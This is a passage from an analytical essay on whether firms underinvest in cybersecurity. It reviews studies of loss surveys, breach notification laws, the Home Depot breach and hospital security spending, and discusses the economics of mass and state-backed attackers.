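of all losses. (This α measures inequality and has nothing to do with the α in the breach functions.) The closer α is to 2, the more unequal the losses. For American household wealth α is about 2.32, which gives the top 5 percent nearly half the total. If a crime affects 2 percent of people, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims. If their losses are as unequal as American wealth, a single answer will supply about half of the estimate. Victims may also be more willing to take part. If half of them respond but only a tenth of other people do, the survey will make a rare crime look about five times as common as it is.

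Florêncio and Herley conclude that such surveys deserve no faith. But an extreme answer may be true, and excluding it can make the estimate too low. They calculate that a sample of 1,000 Americans has only a one-in-ten chance of including anyone from the richest 0.01 percent, who hold 11 percent of the wealth. If losses are this unequal, a survey will usually underestimate them and occasionally overestimate them by a lot, even if every answer is honest.

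Most of the surveys Florêncio and Herley examine asked consumers about their losses, but firms' losses may be even more unequal. In the Council of Economic Advisers' sample of companies, the mean loss in share value was 33 times the median. Florêncio and Herley consider a mean about four times the median high enough to require special sampling methods.

### How firms set their budgets

Exaggerated loss surveys may mislead governments more than they mislead firms, because few firms seem to use them. For *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security* (2006), Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues interviewed 36 American organisations in 2005, including banks, hospitals, manufacturers, universities and small businesses. When choosing hardware and software, about two-thirds relied heavily on their own staff's experience, while only about 3 percent relied heavily on published estimates of losses.

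Most of these organisations started from the previous year's budget and adjusted it for new regulations or expected needs. Only a few did a rigorous cost-benefit analysis or used a formal risk-management method. On average, they attributed 30 percent of their motivation to regulation, 19 percent to what their staff knew about the network, 16 percent to clients' demands and only 7 percent to their own past breaches. Gallaher and colleagues point out that a firm that fixes its budget before examining its needs may spend too much or too little.

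Ten years later, most of the executives that Moore and colleagues interviewed did not feel short of money. Budgets had grown for 88 percent of them, and 81 percent felt that senior managers supported their work. But they lacked skilled staff. When senior managers refused a request, they often did so because they doubted that the security chief could hire enough people to carry out the plan. Government agencies were the exception. One American federal official had to plan purchases three years ahead, and another estimated that his agency was at least two years behind.

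IBM sponsored the 2015 study and recruited most of its participants, and many of the interviews took place soon after a widely reported breach at the health insurer Anthem. Other firms may have less money than the large organisations in that study. In *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, Britain and the United States and found that limited resources were still a barrier, along with a talent shortage and cultural resistance. Larger and high-tech firms tended to be more proactive, which may explain why the executives in the 2015 study complained less about money.

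Most of the executives in that study used frameworks instead of cost-benefit analysis. A framework is a structured list of risks and protections, often adapted from a standards body's list. The executives used frameworks to find gaps in their defences, rank the gaps and explain their plans to senior managers. Only a few calculated a return on investment. One executive called the idea "a fallacy" in security, while another was pleased to have shown that checking software for flaws early saved his organisation $1 million to $2 million. A framework can show that a protection is missing, but not whether the protection is worth its cost. One firm often ignored the ten greatest risks on its framework's list and worked on the eleventh, because its security team thought that one mattered most.

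The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed usually described risk as an expected loss, the quantity the Gordon–Loeb model requires. But in the survey that followed, firms of all kinds had trouble estimating future losses. Finance chiefs were less confident than technology and security chiefs that anyone could anticipate breaches or estimate their cost.

Company boards also have a lemons problem, because they set security budgets on the advice of a security chief whose work they can't judge. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, found that directors without security expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" Some boards rely heavily on the security chief to coach them, even on how to supervise security. For *Cyber security is a dark art*, Da Silva and Jensen (2022) interviewed 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, and they likened the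 chief to a soothsayer. A board that can't tell a well-founded request from an exaggerated one may approve both or refuse both.

### Whether firms miss their own optimum

Slightly more than half of the executives who answered Moore and colleagues' question about spending said their organisations spent too little on security. The question did not specify a benchmark, so they may have meant too little for the firm, for society or for their security framework. Security chiefs also have an interest in larger budgets. They judged other firms more harshly than their own, with 46 percent saying their own organisation spent about the right amount but only 7 percent saying the same of their peers. Another 29 percent volunteered that their peers spent money in the wrong areas, which a larger budget would not correct.

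If a firm can't hire skilled staff to run a new system, another dollar may buy almost no protection. The firm may then already be spending the amount that is best for itself, even though it would spend more if such staff were easier to find.

The lack of cost-benefit analysis doesn't prove that budgets are wrong either. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm could spend half or double the best amount without losing very much, and years of small adjustments might bring its budget within that range. But a firm that starts from last year's budget also keeps any mistakes in it. *Investment decisions in acquiring information security measures*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, notes that researchers have done little to measure how efficient these informal decisions are.

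Sudden increases in spending are better evidence of error. Gordon and colleagues found that firms raise their security spending immediately and significantly after a major breach. This may be sensible, because the breach exposed a weakness they did not know about. It is harder to explain why a breach at one company should greatly change the best budget at another. Yet most of the executives in the 2015 study attributed their managers' support to breaches in the news. One, whose budget had nearly doubled, said that "because of the hype" nobody had refused him money. If little else had changed, either his old budget or his new one was probably wrong, but we cannot tell which from the increase alone.

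Five of the executives felt that senior managers gave them too little support. Their organisations had suffered no recent security problems and saw no reason to do more than the rules required. The organisations may have been right, but one whose secrets had been stolen without its knowledge would have reached the same conclusion.

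## Evidence from different industries on security spending

Executives' opinions about their own budgets can't show whether firms spend too little. A direct test would compare what a firm spends with the amount that would be best for the firm or for society. Researchers can't observe either amount, because both depend on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, which nobody records. Even comparable figures on what firms spend are hard to find.

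Comparing firms that spend a lot with firms that spend little doesn't solve the problem, because firms that expect more attacks have reason to buy more protection. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes research by Li and others that linked security investment to fewer breaches at less digital organisations but more breaches at highly digital ones. The explanation offered is that skilled hackers take the investment as a sign that a target is worth attacking. Alternatively, the organisations most at risk may have bought the most protection.

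Researchers therefore look for occasions when a law or some other outside event changed firms' incentives, and measure what happened next.

### What a firm's response can reveal

The asset in the earlier example has a private loss of $100 million, a vulnerability of 50 percent and a best budget of $6.1 million. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a new law fines the firm $10 million for a breach. The best budget rises to $6.4 million, and the probability of a breach falls from 7.1 to 6.7 percent. A researcher who compared many such firms with firms not covered by the law would find about 5 percent fewer breaches among the covered firms.

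That result wouldn't show whether the firms had been spending too little. If a breach harms nobody else, $6.1 million was already the social optimum and the law has made the firm overspend slightly. If outsiders would lose $300 million, the social optimum is $13.1 million and the law has closed only a twentieth of the gap. The firm responds the same way in both cases because it considers only its own losses. A weak response wouldn't show that firms were already spending enough either, since the fine may be small compared with what a breach costs them anyway.

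To show that firms spend less than the social optimum, researchers need to know the value of the harm prevented and the cost of preventing it. To show that a firm spends less than its own optimum, they need evidence that another dollar of security would have saved it more than a dollar. Few studies provide either kind of evidence.

### Identity theft after the notification laws

Much of the evidence comes from American laws that require firms to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data. California passed the first in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. Other states followed from 2005, and by 2018 all 50 had one. Researchers can therefore compare states that had a law with those that did not yet.

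The comparison would be misleading if states had passed the laws because their firms' security was getting worse. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, attributes California's law to a chance event, the hacking of a state data centre while the bill was before the legislature. The data centre held information about the legislators themselves, and its managers told nobody about the breach for two months. The bill then passed with no votes against it.

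These laws could reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a warning can watch their accounts or block new credit in their name. Firms that fear having to send warnings can improve their security, and only this second effect is relevant to security spending.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, measured the two effects together. They used the identity thefts that consumers in each of the 50 states reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, a total of 800 observations. They chose identity thefts over breaches because firms report more breaches once a law requires it, which makes the laws appear to cause breaches. After allowing for permanent differences between states, national trends, incomes, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, they found that reported identity theft was 5.7 percent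 lower where a law was in force (95 percent confidence interval: 1.7 to 9.8 percent). The published version gives a figure of 6.1 percent.

The result is less certain than that interval suggests. When Romanosky and colleagues used the number of thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the fall was about 4 percent and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce thefts more than weaker ones. The delayed effect was clear a year after adoption, but not after six or eighteen months. Lasting improvements in firms' security should not fade that quickly, so they suggest that consumers may have been more careful for a while and then started to ignore the notices.

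The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but its data cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets and post. In Secret Service cases with a known source, 26.5 percent of the thefts originated from firms. If that share held nationally and the laws affected no other thefts, thefts originating from firms would have had to fall by more than a fifth to lower the total by 5.7 percent. That would be a very large response to a notification letter, especially since fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

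Romanosky and colleagues value the reduction at about $87 million a year by multiplying 5.7 percent by the average number of reports and an average theft of $6,383. But fewer than 3 percent of the estimated 8.9 million victims in 2005 reported the theft to the FTC. If the laws also prevented 5.7 percent of unreported thefts, the figure would be about $3.2 billion. Both figures rely on the kind of consumer survey that can badly misstate losses, and neither is net of the cost of sending the notices and responding to them. The study is therefore evidence that the laws prevented some harm to people outside the breached firms, but it can't show whether those firms had been spending less than the social optimum.

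Critics of the laws replied that external losses were small, because businesses bore about 90 percent of the cost of identity theft. But the business that pays is often not the one that lost the data, as when banks refunded customers after the Home Depot breach.

Later work suggests that the effect of a breach notification law depends on what it requires. Kesari (2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control. According to the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, requiring firms to notify consumers had little effect, but requiring them to also notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches raised reports by 4 percent. People who receive too many warnings may ignore the important ones, or the warnings may prompt more victims to report thefts.

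A law can reduce identity theft without giving firms more reason to prevent breaches. According to Murciano-Goroff, the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found that notification laws reduced identity theft more when they capped the civil penalties for a breach. A cap may lead firms to warn customers sooner, but it also reduces how much they can lose from a breach.

### How quickly firms updated their software

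Murciano-Goroff measured how promptly firms update the server software that runs their websites, a decision they control directly. This software usually reports its name and version to every visitor's computer, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, keeps these reports. Murciano-Goroff used them to track the software of 213,810 American firms with more than 50 employees between 2000 and 2018, and measured its age in months since that version came out. The updates are usually free, but installing them takes staff time and may break parts of the website.

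He compared firms based in California with firms based elsewhere, before and after the state's law passed. He used only industries with local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, because a grocer in Ohio has few Californian customers and therefore no duty to notify them. The main comparison covers about 15,000 firms that used Apache, the most popular server software at the time.

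After the law passed, Californian firms used software that was 10 to 15 days newer than it would otherwise have been. The average age was about 19 months, so this is an improvement of 1.7 to 2.7 percent. The range depends on how one treats the tenth of firms that hid their version number. Firms with more than 250 employees improved by 7 to 8 percent. The law had no measurable effect on firms that used Microsoft's server software, but that software reports only major new versions, so smaller updates would not have shown up.

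The improvement probably prevented very few breaches. Among Apache users between 2005 and 2018, firms with older software were somewhat more likely to appear in a public list of hacked companies. Murciano-Goroff's estimate implies that the odds of a hack are 18.5 percent higher when software is 2.7 times as old. He interprets it as the increase for each extra month of age, but the estimate applies to the logarithm of age. Software that is 2.7 percent newer would therefore lower the odds by less than half a percent, even if age is the real cause. Firms may also have responded in ways that can't be seen from their websites, such as encrypting customer records.

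Firms updated much faster when they learned of a specific danger. In July 2002 a security flaw in Apache became public, and many firms inside and outside California installed the latest version. Murciano-Goroff had to start his comparison after that date so that the rush of updates wouldn't distort his estimate of the law's effect. The episode doesn't prove that the firms had been careless before, because an update is worth more once attackers know about the flaw it fixes.

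A better test of whether firms underspend by their own standards is to tell them about a weakness they already have and see whether they spend more. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Zhuang and others, who told firms about their security vulnerabilities and found that the firms then improved their security. If a firm spends more when only its knowledge has changed, and the danger and penalties have not, it was previously spending less than was in its own interest. This holds only if the information stays private, because the firm has a new reason to repair the weakness if customers or attackers also learn of it.

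### Whether breaches became less common

Studies of breaches reach opposite conclusions. In *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, Vaaler (2023) concluded that state breach notification laws had not reduced the number or size of breaches or the fraud that follows. He suggested several reasons, including that firms have weak incentives to invest in security and may prefer to accept the risk and insure themselves against liability.

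*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* instead reports a significant fall in breaches at firms the laws covered. The fall was larger at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. Covered firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their IT controls. These management changes are useful evidence because underreporting of breaches alone would not explain them.

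Both studies depend on breaches that someone noticed and disclosed. A new law makes firms disclose more breaches, which can hide a real improvement. It also gives firms a reason not to look hard for breaches, since they can't report what they haven't found. These two effects work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, so I would give more weight to outcomes that don't depend on a firm's own reports, such as the age of its software.

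### Whether customers punish a breached shop

Lawmakers expected firms to improve security partly because customers would abandon firms that lost their data. Hydari and colleagues tested this with the Home Depot breach, which became public in early September 2014. They obtained records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores in five unnamed states over 20 weeks, from June to November that year.

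The breach affected every Home Depot store, so no unaffected stores could serve as a comparison. Lowe's, the main competitor, was also unsuitable because it might have gained the customers that Home Depot lost. Hydari and colleagues instead compared the 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

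They found no such difference. But the sales estimate has a standard error of 9 percent, so it can't rule out a fall of more than 10 percent. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 percent. Home Depot sold about $80 billion a year in its stores, so even a 5 percent fall over ten weeks would have cost it about $770 million in sales. The method would also miss any fall that was equally large at both groups of stores, for example if customers everywhere put off home repairs.

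Home Depot seems not to have expected many customers to leave. When it warned investors about the breach that September, it listed legal liabilities, lawsuits and repairs, but not lost sales. If that is typical, notification laws add little to what a firm itself loses from a breach, which would help explain why Murciano-Goroff found such a small response. Firms would still not bear most of the losses to their customers and their customers' banks.

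How much customers lose from breaches is disputed. Marriott, the hotel company, argued in court that nobody could demonstrate economic harm to the more than 130 million people affected by its 2018 breach. In *Breached and Denied*, Pang and Vance (2025) used a breach in South Carolina as a natural experiment to study whether victims were more likely to be refused mortgage refinancing. Such research can help measure external losses, but not how much a firm would have had to spend to prevent them.

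### Voluntary and compulsory spending in hospitals

Hospitals offer more direct evidence about spending decisions because unusually detailed records show which protections they have bought. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) followed 2,386 American hospitals over five years. It classed investments made before a breach as proactive and those made afterwards as reactive. It used a Cox model, which estimates how a hospital's characteristics affect its chance of a breach at each point in time.

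Hospitals' proactive security investments were associated with fewer breaches and were more cost-effective than investments made after a breach. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) calls this "a win-win" because the hospitals save money and their patients suffer less harm. If so, hospitals that waited for a breach were spending too little even judged by their own interests alone.

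The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. A hospital that invests after a breach has already proved vulnerable, and a hospital that invests early may be better run in other ways. The study also uses estimated costs rather than the hospitals' actual budgets.

Waiting can be sensible for a firm even if early protection is better value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection costs a hospital $1 million before a breach and $2 million afterwards. Without protection, the hospital has a 10 percent chance of a breach that costs it $5 million. Waiting costs it $0.7 million on average, a tenth of the $7 million it would pay for the breach and the late protection. This is less than the $1 million for early protection, so the hospital does better to wait. If a breach would also cost patients $10 million, the average cost of waiting to the hospital and patients combined rises to $1.7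 million, and early protection is better for society.

Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments did less good when outside pressure had prompted them. Diminishing returns alone would produce this pattern, since a law adds to what the hospital had already chosen to buy, so the finding isn't necessarily an argument against regulation. In the earlier example with large external losses, the first $6.1 million lowered the probability of a breach by 43 percentage points and the next $7 million lowered it by less than 4, yet society still gained from the extra spending.

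Compulsory spending can also achieve less when hospitals obey a rule without changing much. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security measures symbolically from those that adopt them substantively, and argue that this difference affects how much hospitals benefit from the measures. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found no link between hospitals attesting that they met the requirements of a federal programme for electronic records and malicious breaches by their own staff, so a hospital can meet a fixed standard and remain exposed to a serious threat.

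Kanai and Matsuura's simulations, described earlier, suggest a similar danger in Japan's rating system, where firms may stop at the lowest grade. Their model assumes that a published high rating discourages attackers, but they have no field data to test this. Li's finding about highly digital organisations suggests that visible security may sometimes attract attackers instead.

Firms also respond to the exact wording of a law. Many notification laws make an exception for encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key. According to Murciano-Goroff, Miller and Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with this exception. This shows that hospitals respond to incentives, but they may have paid for the encryption by spending less on something else.

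### Banks, internet providers and utilities

The notification laws provide little evidence about banks, because a federal law of 1999 already required financial firms to disclose breaches. Murciano-Goroff therefore used financial firms to check his method, since California's law should not have changed their behaviour. American banks also kept their losses from online fraud secret when Moore wrote in 2010. Better evidence comes from Britain, where, as described earlier, losses fell after banks had to start refunding victims of payment scams. This suggests that banks could have prevented more fraud than they did when customers bore the loss, although the estimate does not compare the benefit with the full cost to banks and their customers.

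Internet providers differ from banks because outsiders can see some of the results of poor security. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls, often to send junk mail. Moore reports that one botnet, Reactor Mailer, sent more than 180 billion messages a day at its peak and used at least 220,000 computers daily. Since each message carries an internet address, researchers can trace infected computers to a provider without asking the provider. A high count shows where the harm comes from, but it doesn't prove that the provider spends too little, because its customers may be more careless or cleaning their computers may cost more than it is worth. Moore thinks the cleaning is worth subsidising because infected computers harm others.

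It is hard to tell whether power companies and other utilities spend too little on security, mainly because serious attacks have been rare. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that an attacker could destroy a large diesel generator by sending it commands remotely. According to Moore, utilities had been connecting their control systems to the internet, at least indirectly, because this reduced operating costs. But the laboratory test doesn't show how likely such an attack is, and utilities have reason to keep real incidents quiet. The case that they underinvest therefore rests mainly on the incentives described earlier.

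### What each design can and cannot show

| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft in states with and without a notification law (Romanosky and colleagues) | Whether the law reduced harm to people outside the firm | Whether firms or consumers caused the fall, or whether it was worth the cost |
| Age of server software before and after California's law (Murciano-Goroff) | Whether firms changed one security practice | Their total spending, or the best level of it |
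| Recorded breaches before and after the laws (Vaaler; *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*) | Whether disclosed breaches became more or less common | Whether actual breaches did, since the laws also affect detection and reporting |
| Sales at stores near to and far from a competitor (Hydari and colleagues) | Whether customers switched to a nearby competitor after a breach | Small losses of sales, or losses common to all stores |
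| Hospitals that invested before and after a breach (Kwon and Johnson) | Whether earlier investment goes with fewer breaches | Whether the timing caused the difference, or whether waiting was a mistake |
| Infected computers at different internet providers | Where external losses originate | What the providers spent, or what prevention would have cost |

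## The case that firms limit security spending rationally

Nobody has shown directly that firms spend less than the social optimum, and some researchers count this in the firms' favour. Romanosky (2019), in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, argues that there is little reason to reject the hypothesis that firms already take appropriate care, because hardly anyone has tested it. He adds that a firm with no breaches would probably be spending too much.

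The full argument for modest budgets combines four claims:

- Most breaches cost the breached firm little.
- Extra spending would prevent few breaches, because criminals never attempt most of the attacks that are possible.
- Security takes up the time of users and staff, a cost that the security budget leaves out.
- Firms have better uses for the money, including protection against larger risks.

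If all four are true, a firm with a small security budget may be spending the amount that is best for itself, though not necessarily for society.

### What a typical breach costs the firm

A 2016 study by Romanosky covered about 12,000 cyber incidents, using records from Advisen, a company that supplies loss data to insurers. The costs included investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that a typical breach in the study cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of the firm's annual revenue. RAND compares this with an estimate that businesses lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud. eWEEK adds that shops lose 1.3 percent of revenue to missing stock.

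These comparisons understate Romanosky's point, because the fraud and shrinkage figures are annual while his figure covers a single incident. A firm that suffers one such incident every five years loses less than 0.1 percent of its revenue a year on average.

The $200,000 is also about what a typical company spends on information security in a year. A firm that doubled this budget would have to prevent one typical incident every year to break even, which is impossible if it has fewer than one a year.

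But the $200,000 is a median, and a security budget should depend on the average loss. In the Council of Economic Advisers' sample, the average was 33 times the median. If the same ratio held here, the average incident would cost $6.6 million, and doubling the budget would pay for itself if it prevented one incident every 33 years. The more recent British average of almost £195,000 is much lower, but it is based partly on surveys, which usually miss the rare very large losses.

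Some of those losses are enormous. The research company Cyentia studied 103 of the largest incidents since 2015, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The median loss was $47 million, and 28 percent of the incidents cost more than $100 million. Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx each lost more than $1 billion. The costs ranged from 0.1 percent of a firm's revenue to almost 100 times its revenue. These incidents show why a firm can't set its budget by the typical loss, though not how often such large losses occur, because Cyentia chose them for their size. *Data Breach Costs* (2015), by the insurance-data firm NetDiligence, makes the same point in reply to Romanosky, arguing that a company can easily absorb the median cost but not the potential one.

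### Why a low cost to the firm does not settle the question

Romanosky concluded from his figures that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing", in which case government pressure to spend more would be unnecessary. He also noted that breaches seldom affect a company's long-term share price. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, replied that the study leaves out externalities, and that low costs to firms combined with high costs to others are a sign of market failure.

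Home Depot lost slightly less than 0.4 percent of a year's sales to its breach, an ordinary business expense by Romanosky's measure, but by the Council's estimate banks and credit unions lost more than Home Depot did. People who believe that firms underinvest expect this pattern, since they hold that firms spend little because they bear little of the loss. Low private costs therefore can't refute the claim that firms spend less than the social optimum.

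They don't support that claim either, because private costs would also be low if breaches did little harm to anyone. Romanosky suspects that they often do little harm. He cites a survey in which only 13 percent of breach victims lost money, and federal figures showing that only 12 percent of identity theft victims in 2016 had any out-of-pocket expense. He doesn't deny that some victims suffer badly, but he thinks lawmakers still need to find out whether an externality exists.

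These figures weaken the case that consumers suffer large losses, but they leave out losses that fall on banks, as many did after the Home Depot breach.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

A stronger reason for modest budgets is that more spending might prevent very little harm to anyone, including outsiders. Florêncio and Herley (2013) begin *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* with examples of poor security that led to less harm than one might expect. In one survey, 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts, yet fewer than 5 percent of users have an account hijacked in a year. Slapper, a self-spreading program, never did the damage it could have done, even though fewer than 40 percent of system administrators had installed a long-available fix.

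Their explanation is that criminals who want money can't study two billion internet users one by one. They use the same attack on a great many people, and give it up if it doesn't pay. An attack on N users earns

(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the attack works on user i, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the theft, and C(N) is the cost of reaching everyone. The attack is worthwhile only if this total is positive.

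Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $50 per firm and brings in $20,000 when it succeeds, and that it succeeds only at firms that lack a certain protection. If one firm in 1,000 lacks it, the attack brings in an average of $20 per firm, which is less than it costs, so criminals don't attempt it. The unprotected firms are therefore safe from it, and buying the protection would save them nothing.

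A criminal would do better to attack only careless firms, but first has to find them. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, treats this as a problem of diagnosis. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the signs used to pick targets must be 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Among a million targets, a test of that accuracy would find 94 of the 100 good ones and wrongly select about 65,000 others, so only about one attack in 700 would succeed.

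A successful intruder still has to turn access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to pass the money on first. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. Ransom demands avoid some of this difficulty because the victim pays the attacker directly.

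Florêncio and Herley's model covers consumers, but there is some support for applying it to firms. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that developing a new attack has a high fixed cost, so mass attackers should prefer to exploit a single weakness in each version of a program. They report that data on two million attack signatures confirm this. A firm that repaired every weakness would then spend most of its effort on ones that mass attackers ignore. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot write that organisations with strict password rules "appear to suffer the same fate" as those without them.

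This reasoning is a better argument that low spending is best for each firm than that it is best for society. In the example above, if three firms in 1,000 lacked the protection, the attack would earn $60 per firm, which would make it profitable and put all three at risk. Each firm that goes without the protection brings the attack closer to being profitable, but has no reason to count the risk to the others. Florêncio and Herley themselves say that careless users escape harm partly by free-riding, as in Varian's total-effort case.

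The argument is also weaker for a firm that is obviously worth attacking. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, criminals who choose their victims individually need value to be visible and concentrated among a few targets. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude from their analysis attackers with motives other than money, such as many state attackers.

### What security costs in time

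Extra security can cost far more than its purchase price because it takes up users' time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) considers the common advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. If 180 million American adults spent a minute a day doing this, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, he calculates that the cost would be $15.9 billion a year. He puts direct phishing losses at $60 million a year.

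The comparison also holds when measured in time. About 0.37 percent of users fall victim to phishing each year. If each spends ten hours dealing with the consequences, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year to phishing, while following the advice takes 365 minutes. Even if the advice ended phishing completely, it would be worth following only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

Firms face the same problem with their employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new login procedure takes each of 10,000 employees one minute a day, 250 days a year, and that an hour of their time costs $60. The lost time costs the firm $2.5 million a year, more than twelve times the cost of the typical incident that Romanosky found. A security chief who considers only the price of the software may think the firm is wrong to reject the procedure.

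Herley accepts that much security advice is beneficial and objects only that it often costs more than it saves. His calculation is limited to additional precautions, which could save at most the current losses. Existing precautions may prevent much larger losses.

The burden on users can also be a reason for firms to spend more. Herley cites research suggesting that a six-digit PIN can be enough if the website locks an account after repeated wrong guesses. Users don't need complicated passwords if the firm pays for this better system. But the firm doesn't pay for its customers' time, so it may ask too much of them and spend too little itself.

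### Better uses for the money

Firms also have to manage legal, financial, political and supply risks. Romanosky argues that anyone who wants firms to treat security as one business risk among many must accept that some will sensibly give it a low priority.

How much this lowers the best budget depends on what the firm could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example, with a private loss of $100 million and a vulnerability of 50 percent, the private optimum was $6.1 million. Suppose the firm has limited funds and every dollar it invests elsewhere returns $1.30. It should then spend on security only until the last dollar saves $1.30, which lowers the private optimum to $5.2 million. If a breach would also cost outsiders $300 million, the same change lowers the social optimum from $13.1 million to $11.4 million. Better uses for the money therefore justify a smaller budget, but they narrow the gap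 between the private and social optimum only from about $7.0 million to $6.2 million.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko goes further in his essay "Cybersecurity is not very important" (2019). He observes in the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, that breaches are increasing, yet the world is doing remarkably well and none of the predicted digital catastrophes has happened. Odlyzko had long criticised accountants and managers for neglecting security, but in a passage quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2019), he concedes that these "bean counters" were right. He expects society to keep getting by with improvised repairs.

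Odlyzko's evidence shows that societies can prosper with weak security, but more security might still have been worth its cost. Economies also grew while factories polluted rivers, and much of that pollution was still worth preventing.

The absence of a catastrophe so far also tells us little about the risk of a rare one. If a digital disaster had a 2 percent chance each year, there would be a 55 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, Schneier (2019) accepts that poor internet security has not yet affected people enough to become a major issue, but worries that this will change as computers control more physical machines.

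Odlyzko also told Communications of the ACM that firms could have prevented most of the damaging attacks with measures that experts have recommended for decades. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra spending would prevent few breaches. He takes it as further evidence that security was not important enough for firms to bother. A defender of the firms could reply that these measures look cheap only in hindsight, because a firm doesn't know in advance which one it will need and has to maintain all of them. That may be true, but showing it would require figures for what the measures cost to maintain and how much harm they would prevent.

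### What would separate rational restraint from market failure

Counting breaches can't show which view is right. Suppose two firms each spend $6.1 million on security, as in the earlier example, but a breach would cost outsiders $300 million at the first firm and nothing at the second. If a regulator orders both to spend $13.1 million, breaches fall by about half at each. The combined cost of security and everyone's expected losses falls by about $7 million at the first firm and rises by about $3.5 million at the second.

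A useful test must therefore measure the combined cost, including the time users and staff spend on security. The table shows what three explanations of low spending predict.

| Observation | Firms already spend the social optimum | Firms ignore external losses | Firms underestimate their own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical breach costs the firm little | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The law makes firms pay outsiders' losses in full | Spending hardly changes | Spending rises and the combined cost falls | Spending may still be too low |
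| Firms learn privately of a weakness they already had | Spending hardly changes | Spending hardly changes | Spending rises |

The British refund rule for payment scams comes close to the test in the second row. To complete it, researchers would need to know how much banks spent on the new precautions and how much time customers lost to delayed payments.

Researchers could also compare firms that hold similar data but bear different shares of the loss. A shop whose own bank issues most of its customers' cards would pay for much of the fraud after a breach, while a shop that accepts other banks' cards would not. If external losses cause underinvestment, the first shop should spend more on security, and the combined cost should be lower. If both shops spend the same, either the external loss is small or the shop's own losses already justify every measure worth buying.

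### Why regulation may not close the gap

Even if firms underinvest, a rule that makes them spend more can leave society worse off. Romanosky explains that a regulator who requires precautions in advance has to know which ones work. In his view, security specialists have not established this, and the frameworks firms use rest on judgement rather than measured results. Firms that follow a rule based on such a framework may pay for documents, audits and training that prevent few breaches, as the earlier findings on hospitals also suggest.

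A regulator that penalizes firms after a breach doesn't have to choose their precautions, but it can also set the penalties too high. Romanosky warns that the US Federal Trade Commission may act against a breached firm that had taken the efficient level of care, and that its fines may exceed the harm. A firm that expects this will spend more than the social optimum. Penalties that are too low lead firms to spend too little, and a regulator can't set them correctly without an estimate of the external loss.

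Romanosky suggested in 2016 that insurers might do better by charging lower premiums to firms that improve their security. An insurer has a financial reason to learn which precautions work, and can compare claims from many firms. But the article containing his cost estimates, as quoted by OODA Loop, reported no evidence yet that insurance had improved firms' security. He later examined how insurers set premiums and found that many of the factors were things like a firm's size and industry, and that some formulas didn't include its security at all.

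## How an attacker backed by a state changes the calculation

Florêncio and Herley's account of why most attacks never happen covers only attackers who want money, and the Gordon–Loeb model does not cover national assets. Both limits matter when a foreign intelligence service wants something a firm has.

### How a state attacker differs from a criminal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to break into a firm costs $500,000 and has a 5 percent chance of success. If success would earn a criminal group $5 million, the attempt would bring in $250,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the group looks for another victim. An intelligence service that values the same firm's designs at $1 billion will go ahead, because the same attempt is worth $50 million to it on average.

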